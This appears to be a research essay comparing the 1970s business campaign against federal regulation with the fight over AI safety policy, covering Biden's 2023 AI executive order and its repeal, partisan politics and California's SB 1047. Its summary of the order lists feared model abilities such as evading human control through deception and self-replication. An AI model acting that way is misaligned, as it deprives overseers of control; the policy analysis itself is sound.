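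Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977, wanted to sign the bill. Polls showed 2-to-1 public support, and The Harvard Crimson's *Consumers Rain Nickels on Congress* reported that the bill had looked set to pass easily until the Chamber led a huge lobbying campaign against it. The Roundtable lobbied individual members. Dissent's *The Corporate Thrust in American Politics* repeats a scene from Fortune in which two Roundtable lobbyists go through a list of congressmen and wonder whether to use Sears, the department store chain, to reach a member from San Antonio. The House defeated the bill by 227 to 189 on February 8, 1978, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress*.

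Nader, in *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, blamed campaign money for the bill's failure. Members and their staff had repeatedly told him that they had no trouble with the bill's merits but could not risk alienating business donors. The timing suggests that money was only part of the cause. Support in the House fell from 89 percent of those voting in 1971 to 51 percent in 1975, when companies had registered only 139 PACs. By 1978 companies had at least four times as many PACs, but support had fallen only another 6 points.

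Compromise didn't save the bill either. Nader cited a Florida Democrat who had voted for a stronger version as an example of a member of Congress under pressure. This is some evidence against the idea that opponents relax when sponsors ask for less.

A few months later, unions lost the fight for a labor law reform bill that would have sped up union elections and raised the penalties for employers who broke the law. Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, and Mizruchi writes that labor had considered the bill's passage virtually certain. It passed the House but died in a Senate filibuster after another massive business campaign.

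The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, suffered a different kind of setback, losing powers it already had. In 1978 it proposed restricting television advertising to children. Westen, who ran the proceeding, explains in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* that the staff wanted to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand what a commercial is for, and advertising of highly sugared products to children of about eight to eleven. Broadcasters, advertisers and makers of food and toys campaigned against the proposal, partly on free-speech grounds.

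Opponents of the Federal Trade Commission's proposed limits on television advertising to children had good arguments. *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade* (Foote and Mnookin, 1980) criticized the commission for relying mainly on the claim that the advertising was "unfair", a standard with few legal precedents, instead of the narrower, well-established standard of deception.

Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, calls what happened next a "major backlash movement". Congress had to renew the FTC's authorization every three years, and industries with various grievances used the renewal bill to attack the agency. The *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, which became law on May 28, cut the commission's authority over children's advertising, as well as over funeral homes, insurance, product standards and trademarks that had become everyday words. The act also gave Congress a veto over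 FTC rules, though the Supreme Court ended such vetoes in 1983.

The funeral and insurance industries had nothing to do with sugary cereal, but they had their own reasons for wanting a weaker FTC, and the uproar over children's television gave them a good opportunity to act. An agency can therefore lose more in a backlash than the rule that provoked it, and the loss can last. Nader (1999), in *Why is the Government Protecting Corporations That Prey on Kids?*, was still asking Congress to repeal the limit on children's advertising rules 19 years later. The limit is narrower than the flat prohibition he describes. It bars rules based on unfairness, the theory that Foote and Mnookin had criticized, but leaves the FTC free to act against deceptive advertising.

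The last big gain for business was White House control over new rules, which grew out of a 1974 federal appeals court ruling on OSHA's asbestos standard. The court held that a safety rule could be lawful even if it put some firms out of business, and was economically infeasible only if it threatened an entire industry. Companies could no longer expect to win by pointing to their own costs. *Liberalism at Work* describes how they began to argue instead that regulation was damaging the whole economy, and to demand that the government weigh each rule's costs against its benefits.

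The numbers behind this argument were unreliable. The most widely cited estimate came from the economist Murray Weidenbaum, who put the cost of federal regulation at about $66 billion in 1976. He then found that companies spent about 20 times as much on compliance as the agencies spent on administration, multiplied the agencies' 1979 budgets by 20, and got a total above $100 billion. This method does not account for compliance usually costing most in the first years. Cost-benefit analysis of individual rules was no more reliable. One study of the asbestos standard produced 72 results, with benefits ranging from 7 percent of the costs to nearly 28 times the costs.

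Because the results could vary so much, it mattered a lot who did the reviewing. In 1980 the Roundtable proposed that agencies compare the costs of different approaches and that a single office under the president oversee the process. In February 1981, a month after taking office, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12291, which required agencies to send major rules to the White House budget office with an analysis of costs and benefits. Nixon, Ford and Carter had each run milder reviews. President Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 but kept White House review.

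### What survived

Mizruchi points out that business could not close the EPA or OSHA, or repeal the Clean Air Act. He says enforcement "crawled to a standstill" under Reagan. That is probably too strong, since he gives no enforcement data and labels the paper a very rough draft. Reagan's first EPA head resigned in 1983 during a fight with Congress, and in 1990 Congress made the Clean Air Act stricter.

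Backlash can weaken a law without repealing it, so a count of repealed laws would miss some of the backlash's effects. Coates, in *Political Freedom and Economic Constraints*, notes that the antitrust statutes did not change in the 1970s. But companies paid for academic work that favored narrow readings of the statutes, and they helped fund economics seminars that more than 40 percent of federal judges had attended by 1990. Under Reagan, the antitrust agencies lost half their staff and enforcement fell.

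Waterhouse finds in *Lobbying America* that the business coalition also lost its unity during the 1980s and that many of its main goals on regulation and taxes went unmet. Mizruchi thinks the coalition's success was part of the cause, because large companies had cooperated while they faced strong unions and an active government, and went back to pursuing their own interests once both had weakened.

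The difference between the early laws and the late ones strikes me as most relevant to AI policy. The statutes that Congress passed before the Roundtable existed are still in force. The consumer agency had the support of an overwhelming House majority in 1971, but it failed in the House in 1978, even with a friendlier president and a weaker bill. This is one of the few pieces of historical evidence for Callander's claim that an industry's political power grows while legislators wait. But it is a single bill, and the economy changed a great deal between 1971 and 1978, so I wouldn't put too much weight on it.

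### Did the laws cause the reaction?

Economic trouble is the strongest competing explanation for why business organized. When Powell wrote his memo, profits were down, inflation and unemployment were high, and Nixon had taken the dollar off gold a week earlier. New America's *There Wasn't Always This Much Corporate Lobbying* lists slowing growth and rising wages alongside compliance costs as the background to the Roundtable. The Roundtable also absorbed two older groups, which executives had formed to hold down construction wages and to change labor law. Its founders would have had reasons to organize even if Congress had never passed an environmental law.

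But the two explanations overlap. *Liberalism at Work* argues that manufacturers fought regulation so hard because foreign competition and lower profits had left them unable to absorb the cost. The same laws might have met much less opposition in the prosperous early 1960s. Job losses also made the public more receptive to the warning that safety rules destroy jobs.

Campaign finance law explains much of the rise in PACs, though not in lobbying. Before the 1970s, wealthy executives could give candidates almost unlimited sums, so companies had little use for PACs. The Cato Institute's *Neither Mountain nor Molehill* therefore traces the growth of PACs to the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971.

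On November 24, 1975, the Federal Election Commission issued its "SUNPAC" opinion, which allowed the Sun Oil company to use corporate funds to run a political action committee (PAC) and to ask its employees to contribute. The number of corporate PACs more than doubled in the next six months, from 139 to 294. Some of the new committees must have replaced older, less visible ways of giving. But the number kept rising long after the legal question was settled, from 433 at the end of 1976 to 1,206 four years later, so companies also wanted more influence than before.

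The decline of unions helps explain why business won, but not why it organized. Union membership fell from about 35 percent of the workforce in the mid-1950s to 25 percent in the early 1970s, before most of the new rules had taken effect. Unions were among the most committed defenders of workplace regulation, so business faced less resistance as they shrank. The union side had brought the asbestos case, for example, because it thought OSHA's rule was too weak.

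Elinson argues that business's recovery depended on regaining power inside the Republican Party, while most scholars credit new tools such as PACs and better lobbying. He also argues that business's power in the party was never secure. In 1936 party officials asked the American Liberty League, a business group opposed to the New Deal, to keep quiet about its support for their presidential candidate. Nixon's willingness to sign the EPA and OSHA into existence fits the same pattern.

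His argument works better for some of the gains than for others. The consumer agency, labor reform and the FTC all lost while Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency, so business must have persuaded a good many Democrats. White House review and weaker enforcement needed a Republican president, though the mobilization may have helped elect one. Phillips-Fein, in *American Corporate Mobilization and Conservative Politics in the 1970s*, argues that Reagan's 1980 campaign could draw on the new business activism.

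Nobody has measured the provoked share for this period, and my estimates are rough. I think it was high for the FTC limits, because Congress took away the power the FTC was relying on for a specific proposal, and the opponents were companies the FTC had been investigating. It was probably moderate for White House review, because presidents had already begun using it to fight inflation. It was low for labor law reform, because employers had been fighting unions for decades and would have opposed the bill anyway.

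### How much did the Powell memo matter?

Many accounts treat Powell's memo as the plan behind the whole movement. Coates calls it a roadmap and says business generally followed its advice. Powell wanted the Chamber to recruit scholars, monitor the media and go to court, and he suggested that companies spend 10 percent of their advertising budgets on defending free enterprise.

Mark Schmitt, a policy analyst, challenged this account in The American Prospect (2005). Most histories of the American right that he checked did not mention the memo. He found one clear descendant, the Pacific Legal Foundation, which grew out of discussions in the California Chamber of Commerce in 1973. The brewer Joseph Coors seems to have already committed his money to the Heritage Foundation, although writers often say the memo stirred him to fund it. Schmitt thinks many people started the conservative institutions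 of the period without a common plan, and he suspects that liberals like the story of the memo because it makes the right's success look easy to copy.

*The Powell Memo Helped Create Project 2025* (Heer, 2024) reports newer evidence from the podcast series *Master Plan*. The Chamber distributed thousands of copies of the memo and organized two task force meetings on it in 1973. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, attended the one at Disney World. In 1974 the president of CBS wrote that the task force had prompted him to push his network's journalists to be friendlier to business. *Powell Memorandum* (Washington and Lee University School of Law, 2011), which accompanies the school's collection of Powell's papers, confirms that the Chamber printed the full memo after a columnist leaked it in 1972.

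Schmitt was wrong to say that people seem to have forgotten the memo after the leak, but he has the stronger case that it was not a blueprint. Powell wanted the Chamber to run the campaign, whereas the Roundtable, which he had not proposed, did much of the work against the consumer agency. Financial History (2017) says that he "gave voice" to a demand that was already rising, which seems about right. Noah thinks Bryce Harlow, a lobbyist who toured the country urging companies to organize, did more to energize business than Powell did.

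*The Powell Memorandum* is more useful as evidence of what was bothering business leaders. Powell calls Nader perhaps "the single most effective antagonist of American business". Most of the other critics he names are figures of the 1960s left, such as the philosopher Herbert Marcuse and the Black Panther Eldridge Cleaver. His main complaint is that respectable people had turned against capitalism, and he says little about particular rules.

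### How far the parallel with AI holds

Opponents of AI rules are using some of the methods that business used against regulation in the 1970s. In 1980 business attached its demands to a bill the FTC needed, and supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws tried the same with the 2025 budget bill. Business in the 1970s moved decisions to the White House, where it expected a better hearing, much as AI companies now hope for federal preemption. It also learned to talk about the national economy when it meant its own costs, and AI companies similarly warn about losing to China.

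The comparison with the 1970s is weaker on public opinion. A bad economy gave business a sympathetic audience then, whereas AI companies are growing very fast and are unpopular, so they will find it harder to claim that they can't afford an audit. Public worry about AI still won't protect safety laws by itself, since the consumer agency proposal failed despite 2-to-1 support in the polls.

OSHA covered workplaces in every sector, which gave companies with little else in common the same opponent, while the frontier AI laws cover only a handful of developers. A small group can organize faster, as Olson would predict, but it has fewer local ties. The Roundtable could ask a retailer with stores in a congressman's city to help reach him, but few members of Congress have a frontier developer as a large local employer. The wider set of state AI bills, on subjects such as hiring software and chatbots,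 affects many more companies and could produce something closer to the 1970s coalition.

Opposition to AI regulation also formed much faster. Business leaders founded the Roundtable six years after the car-safety law and won their big victories in Congress six years later. Leading the Future, which had crypto's super PAC as a model, appeared less than two years after Biden's executive order. Reformers in the 1960s and early 1970s had several years to pass strong laws while their opponents were disorganized. AI safety advocates had hardly any such period, so the survival of the 1970s statutes is less reassuring than it first appears.

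For supporters of AI rules, the most encouraging difference from the 1970s is that the industry is divided. The Roundtable encouraged its members to appear united in public even when they disagreed in private, and the coalition held together until it had won most of its big fights. The AI companies were divided from the start, with Anthropic funding one side and OpenAI's president the other. That split might end if a federal bill replaced state laws with a single lenient standard, because companies on both sides would save money by following one set of rules.

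## The 2023 executive order on AI and its repeal

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, whereas business took most of a decade to win back ground in Washington in the 1970s. Donald Trump promised to cancel the order within weeks of its signing and did so on his first day back in office. The repeal shows how easily a rule backed by one party can disappear. Some AI safety advocates also conclude that getting the order from Democrats turned Republicans against AI safety as a whole, but there is much less evidence for that.

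### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered far more than safety. It fills 36 pages in the Federal Register and sets out eight principles, on subjects that include privacy, workers' rights, competition and attracting foreign talent. Most of it assigns tasks and deadlines to federal agencies, and the reporting rules for frontier developers take up about one page.

Those rules told the Secretary of Commerce to demand reports from any company that was developing, or planned to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. Safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model. Companies had to report:

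- current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and how they kept the weights secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, and what they had done about any problems

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance on these tests. Until then, companies had to report any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events and self-replication.

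Commerce needed a way to identify such models before anyone had tested them, so the order set temporary thresholds based on computing power. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ basic computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in about 12 days and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

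The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. The Department of Energy had to build tests for nuclear, chemical and biological threats from AI.

The order's reporting rules did not let the government block a model's release. A company could report that its model gave real help with bioweapons and release it the next day. Some safety advocates still thought the rules were worth having, because having to report bad results gives a company a reason to avoid them. Others expected the rules to reduce catastrophic risk only slightly unless stricter ones followed.

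Reporting cost the companies little. Olson's and Becker's reasoning implies that companies should put up little opposition to such a rule, and many of the loudest attacks on the order had little to do with the cost of compliance.

### What opponents attacked

One objection was to the order's legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, pointed out that Biden had imposed testing and reporting rules on AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers to secure the national defense. Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, another free-market group, made the broader point in *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". This objection was to how Biden made the rules, so a statute with the same content would have answered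 it.

Critics objected on technical grounds that the order's compute thresholds were a poor guide to what a model can do. The thresholds could miss a small, efficient model that was dangerous and cover a large one that was harmless. The order partly allowed for this by letting the Commerce Department revise them.

The equity provisions were an easier political target. One of the eight principles committed the administration to "advancing equity and civil rights", and it named Biden's February 2023 order on racial equity among the steps it would build on. A conservative commentary in The Blaze attacked the AI order for its "sections for equity, climate change, and hypothetical existential risks". This is a small example of partisan coding, because it listed existential risk, on which the parties had no settled positions, alongside two subjects on which they already disagreed.

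At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump claimed that the Homeland Security secretary had used AI to censor Americans, and he promised to cancel the order and ban such censorship "on day one", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. The reporting rules for frontier models have nothing to do with censorship. But the order also covered bioweapons, discrimination and disinformation, which gave opponents many things to object to, and a narrower order might have been harder to campaign against.

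### From campaign promise to repeal

The promise became party policy the following summer. The Republican National Committee's executive committee approved a new platform on July 8, 2024, and delegates adopted it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. Republicans pledged in the platform to repeal Biden's order, which they called "dangerous" and said "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". They instead supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Fortune (2024) reported that Trump's running mate, JD Vance, had ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted less AI regulation.

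Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and two of the industry's best-known investors, endorsed Trump in July. In interviews after the election, Andreessen said that Biden officials had told them in the spring that the government wanted only a few large, closely supervised companies to develop advanced AI, and that funding AI startups was pointless.

This is one side's account of a private conversation, and the order's reporting rules would not have had that effect, since a startup whose training runs were far below 10²⁶ operations had nothing to report. Andreessen and Horowitz also had other grievances, including Biden's approach to crypto and a proposed tax on unrealized investment gains. The reporting rule alone does not explain their switch, though fear of what might follow it probably contributed.

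The endorsement also can't explain the pledge, because Trump had made the pledge the previous year. It may have mattered more for what followed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the two investors gave $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed a second order, this one only about AI. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House said that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies and "unnecessary government control" over AI development.

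### One of 78 revocations

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists it among 78 revoked Biden orders and memoranda without singling it out. It appears 59th, between an order on COVID vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Twelve of the 78 only settle who takes charge of an agency when its head is absent. In the opening section, Trump complains about diversity programs, immigration and climate policy but does not mention AI.

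This is good evidence that adoption by one party was enough to get the order repealed. Trump was revoking his predecessor's orders in bulk, so a politically careful AI order with no equity section might well have gone too. On this view, the repeal was possible because safety advocates had accepted a kind of rule that the next president could end with a signature, and nothing they asked for provoked it.

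Trump did, however, keep Biden's order opening more federal land to AI data centers, as Shivaram (2025) reported at the time in *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*. He had also promised to cancel the 2023 AI order more than a year before he took office, and after the bulk revocation he issued a separate order on AI. This suggests that he considered at least some of Biden's policies individually, dropping the AI rules that restrained companies and keeping the order that helped them build.

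Either explanation is probably sufficient, so the order is a poor test of whether milder content would have helped. The order might have survived if Biden's party had kept the White House. Advocates knew that an executive order depends on who is president, and many chose one anyway because they did not expect Congress to act soon.

On its own, the repeal removed what the order had provided and left safety policy roughly where it would have been if Biden had never signed it, apart from the benefits of the months in between. Any further cost has to come from how the fight over the order affected later rules.

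### What survived

The largest loss was the reporting duty, which according to Fortune (2025) was the one major part of the order that remained in force until Trump's first day. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors AI safeguards, told Fortune that by the time of the second order, agencies had already frozen AI work begun under Biden.

Much of the rest survived in some form, because agencies had already turned it into documents, contracts or institutions. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to safeguards for the government's own use of AI and a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements in health programs to AI systems. In October 2024 Biden issued the memorandum on AI and national security that the order had called for, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024).

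The federal AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up inside NIST to do much of the testing, continued operating after the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its most valuable assets were its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or make test results public.

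| Part of the 2023 program | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Developers' reports on training, weights and red-team tests | Ended on January 20, 2025 |
| Commerce's proposed rule for regular reporting | Commerce never finished it |
| AI Safety Institute | Continued under a new name, without "safety" |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Outlasted the order, as voluntary arrangements |
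| Safeguards for agencies' own use of AI | The White House replaced them with its own version in April 2025 |
| Health nondiscrimination rule | The repeal did not cancel it, since changing it takes a new rulemaking |
| National security memorandum | Not among the 78 revocations, but Trump ordered a review of all such memoranda |

After the repeal, the government could no longer require AI companies to report to it, but it kept some of its ability to test their models. The value of the reporting requirement is hard to judge because it lasted about a year at most and the companies' reports were confidential.

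Trump later brought back part of the idea. On June 2, 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure companies. A classified benchmark of cyber ability will determine which models the order covers. The Congressional Research Service says some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, and describes an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

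The new order, unlike Biden's, is voluntary, so a developer can decline a review. But it gives the government a period to examine a model before wider release, which Biden's rules did not. The administration has also gone well beyond voluntary measures at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Republican officials could evidently accept government scrutiny of frontier models when they described it as a security measure and it came from their own president.

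### Did the order make AI safety a Democratic cause?

The case that the order provoked a backlash rests mainly on timing. In 2022 and early 2023, neither party had a firm view on catastrophic risk from AI. Advocates took technical proposals to the people in power, who happened to be Democrats, and within nine months of the signing the Republican platform promised to repeal the order. Thierer called the platform an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden acting alone. The complaint about left-wing ideas also continued after the order's repeal. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump said that states were forcing companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that supported him.

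Republicans did not oppose later AI rules as a bloc, which suggests that the order had not tied the subject to one party. In July 2025, six months after the repeal, all but one Republican senator voted against the moratorium on state AI laws. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found the party openly split when the White House revived the idea that autumn. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of the best-known Republicans in the House, defended the states' right to regulate. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed Trump's AI policy on an adviser from the technology industry whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base".

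Some of this dissent appealed to the same values that Trump had cited against Biden's order. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida argued that free speech was at risk without state regulation, a position that MRC Free Speech America acknowledged while defending Trump's record. Concern about free speech can evidently lead conservatives to support AI rules as well as oppose them.

These Republicans mostly worried about children, jobs and states' rights, and mentioned bioweapons and loss of control much less. Their votes show that the party was not united against regulating AI, but not that it supported the particular rules safety advocates want. Still, a senator who votes to leave state laws alone also protects frontier safety laws, whatever the motive.

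Democrats did not treat Biden's order as giving them a signature issue either. In August 2026, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) reported that the party was still offering one-off proposals, usually from its left wing, that most of its members in Congress had not taken up. Some Democrats feared losing even more support in Silicon Valley, according to another Axios report.

The industry's political network described its opponents differently. Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for Leading the Future and a former adviser to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, told Weigel that Alex Bores was doing the work of the effective altruism movement. Vlasto was a Democratic operative attacking a Democratic candidate, so calling AI safety a Democratic cause would not have helped him, and he tied it to an unpopular subculture instead.

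The order probably gave Republican politicians a reason to distrust anything that resembled it while Biden was their main opponent. The effect seems to have been real but fairly weak. Safety advocates who talked with Republican congressional staff in 2025 reported that many were open to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to see what position Trump would take. He could have led them to support or oppose such efforts.

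### Voters and party leaders by late 2026

Very few voters in either party want AI to advance faster. In a January poll of 8,559 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57 percent thought AI was advancing too fast, 26 percent thought the pace was right and 2 percent thought it was too slow. Even if everyone in that 2 percent was a Republican and Republicans made up only a third of the sample, at most about 6 percent of Republicans wanted faster progress. In the same poll, 69 percent expected AI smarter than humans to be mostly harmful to people. Weigel, citing a November 2025 poll in which 17 percent of Americans wanted greater use of AI in everyday life, wrote that the worry was not tied to one party.

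Voters' attitudes to a particular AI rule can differ from their attitudes to AI, and often follow the party that proposes the rule. An ordinary poll cannot measure this effect, but a survey experiment could. It would describe the same audit requirement to everyone and tell a random half of them that Democrats in Congress wrote it. If Republican support were lower in that half, the party label would be the cause, and the size of the gap would estimate how much support advocates lose when only one party sponsors their bill. The experiment would cost little compared with what both sides spent on the midterms.

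Party leaders have moved further apart than voters have, and most of that movement is recent. After the midterms, the Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) described a growing number of Democratic leaders who see AI regulation as a stark contrast with Trump. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of the Democratic group Tomorrow Together, said the issue had been a "jump ball" at the start of the election cycle and that Democrats now had the lead, thanks to Trump. His group spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, so he has an interest in saying this. But if he is right about the timing, AI regulation became a partisan issue in 2025 and 2026, after the repeal, and Trump's opposition to rules did more to cause this than Biden's order.

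The Democratic data analyst David Shor told the same conference that AI was a rare issue on which voters in both parties embraced regulation. This gives Democrats a strong incentive to make AI regulation their own issue, but the more loudly they do, the harder it may become for Republicans to agree with them. That could undo some of the advantage that safety advocates gained from the elections.

Some Republicans are trying to prevent that outcome. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding, so it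 isn't an AI safety policy win in the sense used here. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026), Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argues that Republicans lost ground on AI safety in the election and could win the issue by 2028 if they wrote the accord into law.

Republican strategists had been worrying about AI since the summer, though mainly about its use of electricity and land. In August the Senate Republicans' campaign arm warned leading AI companies in a private memo that hostility to data centers was ruining the party's chances of holding a seat in Ohio, according to the Drudge Retort's *GOP Issues Stark Warning to AI Companies* (2026), which summarizes a report by Axios. The party later lost the seat. In September, Isenstadt's *Trump pollster gives GOP a data center survival guide* (2026) reported that Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, had advised candidates to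 stress the conditions they would put on data center development.

In the Republican National Committee's post-election planning document, chairman Joe Gruters instead stressed that the party had gone from a 14-point lead among men in 2022 to a 2-point deficit, and that persuadable voters had moved overwhelmingly to the Democrats, according to Hilden's *Internal memo reveals GOP's big problem* (2026). He urged the party to use focus groups to find out why. Republican leaders are still divided over Trump's influence and the party's direction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's grip on his party is in question* (2026), so it is too early to say that they have decided their closeness to technology companies was the mistake.

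### Whether to insist on both parties

Safety advocates disagree about what they should have done differently. Some say they should refuse to endorse any proposal without named supporters from both parties. That rule would have excluded the 2023 order, because an executive order comes from only one party. In their view, going to the White House after legislators say no loses trust that advocates need later. The order made this worse because it delivered little. Its reporting duty could only be a first step, and the way advocates got it made Republican votes for the second step harder to find.

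Advocates who worry that AI safety will come to be seen as a left-wing cause usually cite climate change as a warning. Companies with money at stake worked for decades to make climate policy look left-wing, and many activists made this easier by taking up unrelated causes. These advocates recommend saying nothing in public about unrelated political subjects, finding Republican champions early and giving conservatives their own reasons to care about AI safety. Some would also keep their distance from the field of AI ethics, which studies problems such as biased algorithms and has a left-wing reputation. As a model, the advocates point to the protection of the ozone layer, where experts and industry worked out a solution before the parties took sides.

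The main argument against this strategy is that it may take too long. If dangerous systems might arrive within a few years and Congress is unlikely to act, a partial rule from a willing president does more good than a better one that never passes. The climate example can also support the opposite conclusion. Climate advocates had a nearly universal cause, but it became partisan anyway because their opponents worked to make it so. Careful behavior may therefore offer less protection than its supporters hope.

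Others think advocates should openly side with the left, which already distrusts technology companies. They argue that the movement's wariness of the left has encouraged safety-minded people to join AI companies, where they helped speed up the AI race. Critics usually reply that many people on the left think AI is overhyped, and people who doubt AI will become powerful have little reason to support rules written for powerful AI.

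The state laws suggest that support from both parties is valuable but not sufficient. SB 1047 had it and was still vetoed. The Illinois audit law shows that winning broad support doesn't always require a weaker bill. But Democratic governors signed all of the state safety laws, which makes AI safety look like a Democratic issue regardless of how individual legislators vote.

Advocates now have little choice but to seek Republican votes in Congress. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to pass a safety law that he opposed. Even if he were willing to sign a bill, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster.

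## California's SB 1047 and the accelerationist campaign

Senate Bill 1047 was the first prominent attempt to write AI safety duties into an American statute, which, unlike an executive order, a new president could not revoke. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023, a month before Biden signed his executive order on AI, and introduced the bill the following February. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Republicans had little to do with the defeat. Investors, AI companies, researchers and Democratic members of Congress led the opposition, so the bill is an example of resistance to a safety rule that wasn't driven by party loyalty.

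### What the bill would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and the computing power cost more than $100 million. A company could also take on the bill's duties by fine-tuning someone else's covered model, which means adjusting it with further training. That applied only if the company used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. These developers would have had to:

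- secure the model against theft and misuse before training began, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test it
- assess before release whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests
- hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2026, and publish the report with sensitive parts removed
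- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours

The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that committed serious crimes with little human oversight. Other harms of similar severity also qualified.

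Under Biden's order, a company could report that its model was dangerous and release it anyway. SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged their own models without needing a license, but the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release or sued after a disaster. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have carried a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation, on top of any damages.

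The bill also protected whistleblowers, made cloud companies check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Its planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, had little to do with catastrophic risk and came from one of the bill's sponsors, a progressive nonprofit. Scott Alexander, who told the supporters' side on his blog Astral Codex Ten, partly from anonymous sources, thinks somebody made a deal to combine the nonprofit's wish list with the AI safety advocates'.

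The largest developers had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, so the testing would have cost them little extra, but the bill would have made them legally liable for doing it badly.

### The campaign against it

Andreessen Horowitz ran the most visible campaign. It launched a website, stopsb1047.com, where it claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and supplied a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The startup investor Y Combinator organized an opposition letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

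Both firms presented themselves as defending small companies against a law that would protect the market leaders, but the market leaders didn't want it. Transformer found no big technology company that publicly supported the bill. IBM opposed it, and Google opposed it unless Wiener made changes. Seven of the main AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, either lobbied against it or belonged to trade groups that did. As Transformer concedes, membership in a trade group is weak evidence of what a company thinks, but companies seldom pay to stop a law they expect to gain from.

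Some start-up founders had their own complaints. Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law (*AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*) that he and others had talked with Wiener's office early on and became "much more public" only when the resulting changes did not satisfy them. His opposition was fairly clearly provoked, since he objected to the wording of this particular bill.

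In early August, opposition spread to universities and Washington. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication hostile to the bill, described a single week of critical white papers, op-eds and letters. Well-known researchers, including Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. On August 15, eight California Democrats in the US House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi announced that she opposed it too.

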